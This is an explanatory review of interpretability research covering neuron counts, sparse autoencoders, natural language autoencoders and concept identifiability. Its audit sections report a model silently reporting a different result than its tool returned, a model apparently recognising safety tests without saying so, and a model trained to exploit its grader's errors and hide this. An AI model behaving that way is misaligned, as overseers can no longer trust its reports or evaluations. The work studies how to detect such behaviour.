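Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed many more of them. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which don't use a mixture of experts.

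| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per word piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The table measures how long a full explanation would be. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand why a model chose one word piece. The numbers don't show that neurons are polysemantic, because a larger model may simply represent more concepts and finer ones, each with a clear meaning. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to large models, since their loss is lower to begin with and a 2.9 percent rise is therefore a smaller absolute increase.

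The 200 neurons for verb agreement don't contradict this, because the two tasks were different. Arora and colleagues had to explain only a preference between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at its average, whereas the pruned models had to predict every word of ordinary text nearly as well as they did before pruning.

inneratom-ai also question how typical the original measurement was. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active for every word piece, untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from about 8 to 18 percent, though a ranking of all the neurons together brought the necessary share down to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the word pieces. A standard clustering program that grouped the same word pieces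 made the neurons look almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word piece. They also plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent.

### Unusual texts and complex behaviour

Another doubt concerns the texts researchers use to test neurons. One of the original reasons for studying networks from the inside was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the two Goodfire publications but argues that a theory should be judged on unfamiliar cases. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, odd word pieces known to make models misbehave, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also proposes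 that an explanation should allow better predictions of the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt.

The post contains no measurements, so it doesn't show that neurons would fail on such texts. But a neuron could easily have one clear role in ordinary text and respond to something quite different in gibberish, and a description based on its strongest activations in ordinary text would miss this. Those cases would matter most to an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour.

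Several well-known researchers doubted that the findings changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, collects their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

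Potts and Hilton replied to the essay before the companion paper and the work by Shone and Dunlap came out, so "a hunch" no longer fairly describes the evidence. Hilton's objection has held up better. A label for every neuron wouldn't explain how thousands of them together produce a plan or a lie, just as a dictionary doesn't explain a novel. So far, researchers have traced only simpler behaviours through neurons, such as verb agreement or naming the capital of the state a city is in.

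The dispute concerns the neurons inside feed-forward blocks, but many probes and steering vectors work on the residual stream, the running total that has no special axes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If she is right, each side of the dispute is correct about a different part of the model.

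Because components overlap in the residual stream, even an analyst who knew what every neuron meant could not tell from the weights alone which connections the model uses. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that when many meaningful components share this limited space, the weights can imply strong connections between components that are never active together. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of word pieces.

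## Finding concepts without naming them first

The residual stream has no special axes to read, so researchers use dictionary learning to find its concepts without naming them first. Given a large collection of activations, a program searches for a set of directions, called a dictionary, from which it can approximately rebuild every activation. People examine what the directions stand for only after the program has found them.

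### One equation with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for image classifiers all solve the same problem. Let A be a table with one picture's activation in each row. The program looks for two tables, U and V, that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between A and its rebuilt version. Each column of V is a direction in activation space. Each row of U lists how much of every direction goes into one picture's activation. The methods differ in the constraint they add:

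- K-means clustering allows each picture only one direction, with a coefficient of 1. The direction is the average activation of a cluster of pictures.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, and the columns of coefficients too.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either table.

The constraint can completely change the answer. Suppose three photo fragments have activations (4, 0) for stripes, (0, 4) for grass and (3, 3) for stripes in front of grass, and the dictionary can hold two directions.

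| Method | Dictionary | Description of (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | (3.5, 1.5) and (0, 4) | the first direction only |
| PCA | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 4.24 × the first, 0 × the second |
| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 × the first, 3 × the second |

K-means has to put the mixed fragment in a cluster with either the stripes or the grass, and both choices fit equally well. PCA rebuilds every fragment perfectly, but its directions represent "stripes plus grass" and "stripes minus grass". Only NMF finds the two concepts, partly because two of the fragments contain only one concept each.

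Fel and colleagues compared the methods on a late layer of three image classifiers, using 16,000 pictures for each of ten classes. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Relative error in rebuilding | Coefficients equal to zero | Difference between dictionaries from different subsets of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

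PCA is mathematically guaranteed to have the smallest reconstruction error, but its directions changed most when the pictures changed. It can also overlook a concept that every picture shares. If all the pictures of dogs show a head, the head adds little to the variation that PCA looks for. Fel and colleagues chose NMF as the best compromise.

### From picture fragments to concepts

ACE, the earliest of the automatic methods, cuts pictures of one class into segments of several sizes. It enlarges each segment, fills the rest of the frame with a uniform value, and runs the result through the network. K-means then groups the activations, and a clean-up step removes clusters that look like outliers. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object that the filling may bias the activations, that a segment can belong to only one cluster, and that the clean-up may discard something important.

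CRAFT starts with the pictures the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It cuts rectangular crops from them, which leave no blank areas to fill. In a convolutional network, it averages each crop's activation over all positions, so that grass at the top counts as the same concept as grass at the bottom. NMF then produces the dictionary. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reconstruct the picture's activation. For the class "chain saw", the crops with the highest coefficients showed engines, saw blades, heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

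Late layers tend to merge the concepts within a class, because the network only has to separate the classes from each other. When a concept looks incoherent, CRAFT therefore takes the 10 percent of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept and repeats the factorisation on their activations in an earlier layer.

A small error in rebuilding an activation can change the network's decision. Suppose a network outputs "train" if 100 times the second number of an activation is more than 5, and "bus" otherwise. For the activation (10, 0.1), the product is 10, so the network outputs "train". If the dictionary rebuilds this activation as (10, 0), the error is only 1 percent of the activation's length, but the product is now 0 and the network outputs "bus".

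Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found this problem in practice. When they took pictures that a network had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, the network classified only 40 percent of the "train" pictures correctly. Their own method adds a term to the NMF objective that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, and it preserved all the predictions in this test. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked "head" as the most important concept, while the new method ranked "fur" first. Preserving the predictions rules out some bad dictionaries, but two dictionaries could both preserve them and still divide a rabbit into different concepts.

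### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for language models has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns the dictionary and the coefficients together. It requires the coefficients to be non-negative and nearly all zero, so the dictionary can contain many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, as superposition would require.

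Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the basic version as

z = W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = ReLU(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a score for each latent and replaces negative scores with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises

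‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in a)

where the number λ sets the price of using latents.

Take an activation with two numbers and an SAE with three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder use the same directions and subtract 0.5 from each score, and let the other constants be zero. For x = (2, 0.2), the scores are

2 − 0.5 = 1.5

−1 + 0.17 − 0.5 = −1.33

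−1 − 0.17 − 0.5 = −1.67

After the ReLU step, only the first latent is nonzero, with a value of 1.5. The decoder returns 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.15, so the loss is 0.44. Training could reduce the loss to about 0.24 by subtracting only 0.05 from the scores, which raises the first latent's value to 1.95. The error alone would be smallest at a value of 2, but the penalty keeps the value just below that. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k highest scores.

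Real SAEs are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained one with 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and one with 131,072 on a layer of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as its layer had dimensions. Between 80 and 320 latents were active for a typical word piece.

### What the latents seemed to show

In 2023, researchers trained SAEs on small transformers and found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and others applied it to GPT-4 and open models. Barez and colleagues date its first use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. The latents in these studies often seemed to correspond to recognisable things, such as people, places, grammatical patterns, or behaviours that matter for safety.

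These results attracted so much attention because nobody had labelled the concepts beforehand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in an SAE's training rewards latents that people can understand. Readable latents were therefore an encouraging discovery, but researchers still needed other evidence that the latents matched what the model represented.

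### Latents that split or absorb each other

A larger dictionary may divide one concept among several latents, for example by replacing a latent for "dog" with latents for different breeds. This is called splitting. It may be harmless or even useful, but it makes the apparent number of concepts depend partly on the dictionary's size.

Absorption causes more trouble, and the penalty on active latents encourages it. Suppose the direction for words beginning with "s" is (1, 0), the direction for "stone" is (0, 1), and the activation for "stone" is their sum, (1, 1). Two latents with these directions reconstruct the activation with values of 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent. The latent for "s" then stays at zero for "stone", and an analyst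 who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the word's first letter.

Zhang and colleagues examined such cases in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the latent for "s" did not respond to 682 word pieces that begin with the letter. For 306 of these, a latent for the fragment "st" responded instead. But that latent also responded to "estanding", so it didn't represent a subset of the words beginning with "s". In 99.99 percent of cases, neither latent's set of word pieces contained the other's. The usual account, in which a narrow concept absorbs part of a broader one, is therefore too simple.

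Allowing more latents to be active at once reduced the problem. When the narrower latent was active, the probability that the broader one was also active rose from 0.41 to 0.99. But at the highest limits on active latents, individual latents became polysemantic again, which SAEs were supposed to prevent.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers don't know the true concepts in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations whose concepts they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents per activation.

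When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, with one finding just 3 of 3,200. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in text are, Top-K recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Top-K's success in the easier case shows that the task was possible, so the failures can't all be blamed on dictionary learning itself. But an SAE can rebuild activations quite well from largely wrong directions, and it is most likely to miss the rare concepts that an auditor may care about most.

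For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network was random. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and in a third the directions could move only a little from their random starting points. The scores were surprisingly close:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
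| Rebuilding activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of describing latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the third version were only partly random. They had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can still tilt until its cosine with the concept is 0.6, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. The comparison shows that high scores don't require accurate directions, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

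Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Another language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and tested each description by using it to judge whether the latent had responded to marked word pieces in a passage.

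In the larger models, descriptions of latents scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word piece a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network normally starts from the same list whenever it receives the same word, so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday" even in a network that has learned nothing.

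In trained networks, latents from later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of word pieces, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. An SAE can therefore pick up something that a model has learned, but we can't tell from the score for its descriptions whether it has done so.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A more practical test of SAEs is whether they outperform simpler tools at a useful task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each question, they selected the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average values differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear probe on those values. The competing methods worked directly on the model's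 activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods using validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured their performance on test data, because choosing by test results would have favoured whichever group had more methods. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result.

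Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no consistent advantage with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts. SAEs might have helped under these harder conditions because a few meaningful latents should be less likely to mislead a probe than thousands of raw numbers. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied on a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also on one that seemed to concern materials for scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant latents slightly improved its results on translated texts.

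Two other comparisons from 2025 had similar results. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared methods of detecting concepts and steering models, and SAEs did worse than simpler alternatives, including ordinary prompts. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

A probe on the activations unsurprisingly does at least as well as one on the latents, because an SAE computes its latents from the activations and loses some information in the process. These comparisons also use concepts that somebody has already named and labelled. They are a good reason to use a simple probe for such concepts, but they hardly test what SAEs seem best suited to do, which is to suggest concepts that nobody has thought to label.

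### What SAEs remain good for

Several studies support this narrower use. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one in which SAE latents helped researchers find and remove a classifier's bias, and another in which the latents revealed undesirable preferences in a model trained to judge answers. They caution that each study covers only one example and that the comparisons with simpler methods vary in rigour. In their own experiments, SAEs at first seemed good at exposing badly labelled datasets, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs, which their June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls "a valuable tool".

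Zhang and colleagues report an unplanned discovery in one SAE. A latent for forms of the word "add" and a latent for verbs about sorting were both active for "add", "insert" and "delete". Neither latent alone represented this group, but a simple rule described it with an F1 score of 0.94. Other pairs of latents had no recognisable meaning in common, even though they were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. An SAE can therefore suggest concepts to investigate, but some of the suggestions will not be useful.

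### How a latent gets its name

A latent is initially just a direction and a threshold, with no name. To name it, a person or a language model usually looks at the passages where its value is highest and describes what they have in common. A second step tests how well the description predicts the latent's values in other passages. Šekrst and Geld note that this test cannot distinguish a description of what the latent detects from a description of something that merely tends to occur with it. A label based on something that merely co-occurs may fail when the texts change.

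The choice of test passages can also make a label look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a latent responds to 100 of every 100,000 word pieces, and its label correctly predicts all of these but also wrongly predicts a response for 2 percent of the rest. In a test with 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the label makes only two mistakes. In 100,000 word pieces of ordinary text, it makes about 2,000 false predictions and 100 correct ones.

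Searching for a latent that fits a concept and searching for a concept that fits a latent can give conflicting answers. For example, a latent might respond to 20 passages about tigers and 100 about cars. It may be the best detector of tigers in the dictionary, but "cars" describes it far better, with an F1 score of 0.91 compared with 0.29 for "tigers".

Zhang and colleagues measured this conflict on artificial data with known, overlapping concepts. For each concept, they selected the latent or combination of latents that detected it best, then checked which concept best described that selection. When the latents that covered a concept also covered another concept entirely, the best description was a different concept from the original in 80 to 83 percent of cases. This happened in less than 5 percent of cases for concepts that lay inside another concept's region but contained no other concept.

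They also studied 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using exactly defined concepts such as "begins with b". For each concept, they chose the most selective latent that responded to at least 70 percent of the concept's word pieces. Only 5 percent of the latents chosen for single letters closely matched the letter. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect something like "b near the start". A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on word pieces held back for testing, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Going from a concept to a latent and back led to the original concept just 0.3 percent of the time.

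Spelling is a demanding test because the definition is exact. A label like "legal language" would leave more room for harmless error. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an SAE as a dictionary with one entry for each human concept, and a label that passes a standard test may still be wrong about many of the cases that matter.

### Replacing the dictionary with English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the separate naming step by using text instead of coefficients. Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, in a paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word piece and writes four or five short passages about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild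 the activation. If h is the activation and t is the text, training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(t)‖²

The constraint in this case is that everything the reconstructor needs must pass through a few hundred word pieces.

Training had two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many text snippets, describing what a model reading them might be processing. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. In the second stage, the verbaliser wrote several texts for the same activation, and reinforcement learning made texts like the more successful ones more likely, while the reconstructor trained on the same texts. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to its earlier style.

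The first stage is needed to keep the text readable. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as the rebuilt activations continued to improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. This fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

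They tested for a private code between the two copies by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. These changes did little harm, so the ordinary meaning of the words apparently carried most of the information. The passages also became better at revealing known facts about the input, such as a user's occupation, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. A language model could probably have answered all these questions well from the original input, so the gains show that the passages improved but not that an NLA was needed.

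Editing the texts can also steer the model. When Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's text for the end of the previous line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

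### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to users who had written in English. The NLA texts mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model began to reply in it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are much stronger evidence of faulty data than the NLA texts alone.

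In another case, the model used a program to do a sum. The researchers had rigged the program to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The NLA texts were useful for suggesting an explanation, that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of SAE latents was useful for checking it. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the program had returned anything, which supported the explanation.

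The audit also examined whether the model recognised safety tests without mentioning this in its output. The researchers took 50 places from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 texts referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding met this criterion, although the model's output never mentioned a suspicion of being tested. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations with users.

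Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The share of transcripts that seemed to show awareness fell or stayed the same in every test. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also moved the measure as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use but don't think the experiments show that this state is a belief. A state that responded to artificial prompts or to the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. Noël's word-counting classifier gives some support to this objection, since it separated test prompts from real ones by their format.

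In a final experiment, an AI agent had to find a motive, already known to the researchers, behind the odd behavior of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit the errors of the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. The training led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in recipes. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the agent found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents with other tools. SAEs didn't help; they revealed a latent for chocolate in recipes but not why the model added it.

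Earlier work found that SAEs could help in this game if they were trained on the documents that taught the model its motive. An SAE trained on other text may have no latent for such a rare idea. The verbaliser has an advantage because it starts as a copy of the model under investigation and already contains the knowledge. It still failed in more than four out of five attempts, and an NLA trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive at all.

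### Fluent text with false details

NLAs often invent details. In the rhyme example, the text mentioned a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad statements about the topic were more reliable than names and quotations, and that statements that recurred at several neighbouring places were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the texts for themes.

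*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model checked every claim against the passage that produced the activation. As a test of usefulness, it also had to pick the passage's real continuation from ten candidates, using only the NLA's text.

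| Model | Claims that the passage contradicted or didn't support | Correct continuation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The texts were thus highly informative but mostly unsupported. One passage gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The NLA's text gave three wrong names but correctly conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name. That may be enough to rebuild most of the activation, so training rewards the text despite the false names. The percentages may also overstate the errors somewhat, because a correct statement about what the model was planning to write next would count as unsupported if the passage didn't contain it.

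It is unclear whether longer training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the rebuilt activations improved. The results may differ because the two groups used different models and counting methods.

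The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation of length 1 that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Learning from the text that the direction is horizontal rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's expected squared error stays the same. Their alternative trains the reconstructor to remove random noise from an activation using the text. A noisy activation that could have come from either "up" or "right" is easier to restore once the text has excluded "up". This method kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

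Šekrst and Geld argue that the difficulty is more basic, because a text can identify an activation without describing it. If the verbaliser produced "a poem about the sea" for every activation from a contract, the reconstructor could learn the connection and rebuild those activations well. The first stage of training and the penalty on changes of style make such a crude code unlikely, and the paraphrasing tests are evidence against it. But none of these ensures that a statement such as "the model suspects a test" is true, and nobody can check such a statement against the input the way they can check a concept's name.

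Another suspicion is that the verbaliser merely guesses the input and comments on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with versions of a language model trained to hint at different secret words without saying them. When three versions received the same text, the same verbaliser gave a different answer for each, so it must have used something in the activations besides the text.

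Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, a book's period, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original documents. The NLA apparently brought out information that the model had but could not readily report. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the documents alone, so some models can infer this information without an NLA.

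Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this from the beginning, the texts became vague. With ordinary training, all their measures improved over the first 100 steps, but the texts later became less likely to reveal the period of a book or a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even as the rebuilt activations continued to improve.

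Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits, including its audit of Opus 4.8. NLAs' weakest results so far are on questions about why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could tell if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements raised the score beyond its early level. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. People and programs making these predictions can read the transcript, and adding NLA texts to it did not improve the predictions.

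## Why activations alone do not settle which concepts are there

K-means, PCA and NMF produced three different dictionaries for the same three photo fragments, and even PCA's perfect reconstruction did not mean it had found the right concepts. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the analyst's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the concepts.

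Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, make this definition exact. Their concept models have two parts: a distribution for how often each combination of concepts occurs, and a rule for how concepts produce activations. Together, the two parts imply a distribution P of activations. A class of models is identifiable if, for any two models M and M′ in it,

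P = P′ implies that M and M′ differ only by harmless changes

The definition treats P as known exactly, as if the analyst had infinitely many activations, so more data cannot remove this kind of ambiguity.

### Rotating the concepts

The simplest failure needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that the concepts c are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The network mixes them linearly:

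z = Gc

Here z is the activation, and each column of G is one concept's direction. Now take any rotation R, replace the directions with GR and replace the concepts with Rᵀc. Since RRᵀ is the identity,

(GR)(Rᵀc) = Gc = z

so every activation stays exactly the same. The new concepts are also independent standard Gaussians, because their covariance is RᵀR, which is again the identity. Nothing in the activations favours the old concepts over the new ones.

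In two dimensions, let the concepts be stripes, s, and grass, g, and let the activation be (s, g). A rotation by 45 degrees gives

p = (s + g)/√2 and q = (s − g)/√2

Both p and q have a variance of 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so p and q meet the same assumptions as s and g. The cloud of activations thins out equally in all directions, so no particular axes stand out.

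The two descriptions can explain the same decision quite differently. Suppose the zebra score is 3s + g, and a photograph has s = 1 and g = 1. The score is 4, and stripes contribute three quarters of it. In terms of the other concepts, the same score is 2.83p + 1.41q, and the photograph has p = 1.41 and q = 0, so "stripes plus grass" contributes all of it.

### Two accounts of one neuron

Ambiguity can also arise without rotation. Squires and Ravikumar describe two models in which the concept and the activation each have only two possible values. For example, suppose a neuron has a high value for half of all photographs and a low value for the rest.

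| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the concept | 75% | 50% |
| High values among photographs with the concept | 67% | 100% |
| High values among photographs without it | 0% | 0% |
| High values among all photographs | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of the concept when the value is low | 50% | 0% |

The neuron is an unreliable detector of a common concept in the first model and a perfect detector of a rarer one in the second. Squires and Ravikumar describe the choice as a tradeoff between uncertainty in measurement and natural variation in the concept. If the first model is right, a low value leaves an even chance that the concept is present, whereas if the second is right, the concept is absent. An analyst could decide between the models with labels for a few hundred photographs, which is a large advantage of starting from a concept that one can name.

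### Assumptions that leave one answer

Without labels, an analyst has to assume something about the concepts, such as that they are independent but not Gaussian. Suppose s and g are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the activations lie at the four corners of a square. Only the original axes then give independent concepts. After the 45-degree rotation, for example, p and q are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because q must be 0 whenever p is 1.41 or −1.41.

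Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994. If the mixing is linear and loses no information, and at most one of the independent concepts is Gaussian, the directions are unique apart from their order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for these directions. The theorem does not cover superposition, in which there are more concepts than dimensions. It also assumes that concepts are independent, which they seldom are in real photographs, where zebras, for example, usually stand on grass.

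Sparsity can determine the concepts uniquely even when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, if only one concept is active at a time, all the activations lie on three rays, and a rotated set of directions would miss them. More generally, each activation has only one description if it contains at most s concepts and no direction in any set of 2s is a combination of the others. If there were two different descriptions with at most s concepts each, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. The directions themselves are also unique apart from order and scale, though the proof is longer.

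In 4,096 dimensions, this condition can hold for up to 2,048 active concepts. But the version of the theorem that Squires and Ravikumar prove also requires every combination of s concepts to be possible. With 16,384 concepts and 64 active at a time, there are about 10^180 combinations, and many of them may never occur in any text. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also don't enforce the condition on the directions, although an analyst can check the learned directions afterwards.

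Data from several environments can also identify the concepts. For example, a second collection of photographs might vary more in stripes than the one that produced the round Gaussian cloud, so that the variance of s is 4 instead of 1. Stripes and grass are still uncorrelated there, but the covariance of p and q is now (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the stripe and grass axes are uncorrelated in both collections. This works if the network mixes the concepts the same way in every environment and the concepts stay independent.

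Intervening on the concepts is the most direct way to identify them. If someone changes only the stripes in a photograph, the activation moves along the stripe column of G, however the concepts are distributed. Pahde and colleagues relied on this when they added timestamps to medical pictures to find the true direction for "timestamp". But it is difficult to change one concept alone. Painting stripes on a horse, for example, also changes its contrast and brightness.

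### Learning from sharks and turtles

All of these examples assume linear mixing. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that comparing classes can identify concepts without assuming linear mixing or a particular formula for the distribution. In its main example, the class "shark" involves the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the class "turtle" involves "shell" and "ocean".

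Under certain assumptions, the concepts that only one of two classes has do not mix with the concepts of the other class. For example, comparing turtles with sharks separates "shell" from "ocean". The assumptions are that the analyst knows each picture's class, that the concepts are independent within a class, that a smooth, reversible function turns concepts into pictures, and that the classes affect the concepts in sufficiently varied ways. The analyst must also choose a model with no more links between classes and concepts than necessary.

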